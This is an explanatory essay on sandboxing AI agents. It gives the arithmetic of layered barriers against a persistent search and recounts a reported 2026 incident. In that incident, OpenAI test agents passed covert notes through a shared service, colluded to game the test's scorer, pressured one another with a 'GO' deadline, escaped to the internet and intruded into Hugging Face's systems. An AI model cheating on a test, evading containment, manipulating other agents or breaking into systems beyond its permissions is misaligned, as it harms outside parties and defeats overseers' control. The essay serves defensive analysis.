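A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Engineers often place several barriers around a risky component. If three barriers each let through one accidental action in a hundred, and they fail independently, one accidental action in a million gets through all three (0.01³).

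This calculation doesn't apply to a component that searches for a way through. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing a barrier on each attempt, and keeps its position once it is through. It needs 100 attempts per barrier on average, or 300 for all three. Each barrier therefore only adds to the number of attempts a persistent agent needs, whereas it multiplies the protection against accidents.

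Running many agents makes a breach more likely. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If the agents can communicate, the rest can then use the same gap.

Monitoring restores some of the protection. If a monitor has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that 300 attempts all go unnoticed is only about 5%. But this helps only if someone stops the agent when the alarm goes off. All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, because an agent can learn from its failures.

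### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company was running an internal test of the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

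Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other there. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the notes, but the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and blocked the routes it had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and another route to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents.

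The agents don't seem to have intended harm. One of Hugging Face's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for joining, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

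Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

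The incident also included something close to prompt injection between agents. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate each other, because they didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

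The barriers were less independent than they appeared because the sandboxes, which separated the agents from each other, all depended on the same service. After an agent's run ended, what it had learned stayed on the message board, so later agents didn't have to start again.

Most of what is known about how well the safeguards worked comes from OpenAI's own account. The independent investigators focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned repairs from their review.

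### Precedents for a searching insider

Security engineers can fairly object that none of this is new to them. They have always assumed an adversary who searches for gaps. OpenAI likewise writes in its technical report that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and lists least privilege, isolation and strong authentication as still essential. Even the message board has a precedent in Butler Lampson's 1973 description of how a confined program can pass on information through a channel that nobody intended for communication.

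Established security practice also deals with adversaries inside the barriers. Analysts who study malicious software run it in a sandbox and assume it will try to escape. Companies protect themselves against trusted employees, for example by requiring two people to approve a payment and recording who opened which file.

This objection is largely right about the remedies. Giving each sandbox its own credentials and its own copy of the software service would have removed the agents' meeting place, and stopping the test after the June alert would have allowed more time. Neither measure requires a new kind of engineering. OpenAI's plan for more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and closer monitoring also consists largely of familiar measures.

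But agents differ from these adversaries in ways that affect how well the remedies work. Malicious software usually follows the methods its author built in, so blocking those methods often contains it, but OpenAI's agents found new routes within about a day of the July repairs. An analyst can also isolate malicious software almost completely, whereas an agent needs tools to do useful work, and any of those tools could give it a way out.

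Employees have jobs and reputations to lose, and most would hesitate to join 700 colleagues in breaking into another company. The two-person rule also requires the second person to judge independently. If a second copy of the same model reviews a request, it may well make the same mistake, as the experiments on voting showed.

OpenAI recommends several independent controls and argues that agents would have to get around all of them at the same time. This is true only if defenders detect and undo each breach before the next. In July, the agents got past one barrier at a time over several days and kept what they had gained.

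Containment therefore carries over with changes. Developers have to treat a capable agent as an adversary even when its task is ordinary and no outsider is attacking. They should also expect repeated attempts and give someone the authority to stop a run at the first unexplained alarm.

They can also try to make agents less likely to start searching for gaps. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard harness and instructions for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from one test. A 100-fold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attacking agents, and a single agent can be enough to find a gap and share it.

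OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence, since they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. A test designer can remove unsolvable tasks or accept "I could not solve this" as a valid answer. Training can also reward that answer, but the file reviews described earlier suggest that developers can't rely on training to keep an agent inside its sandbox.
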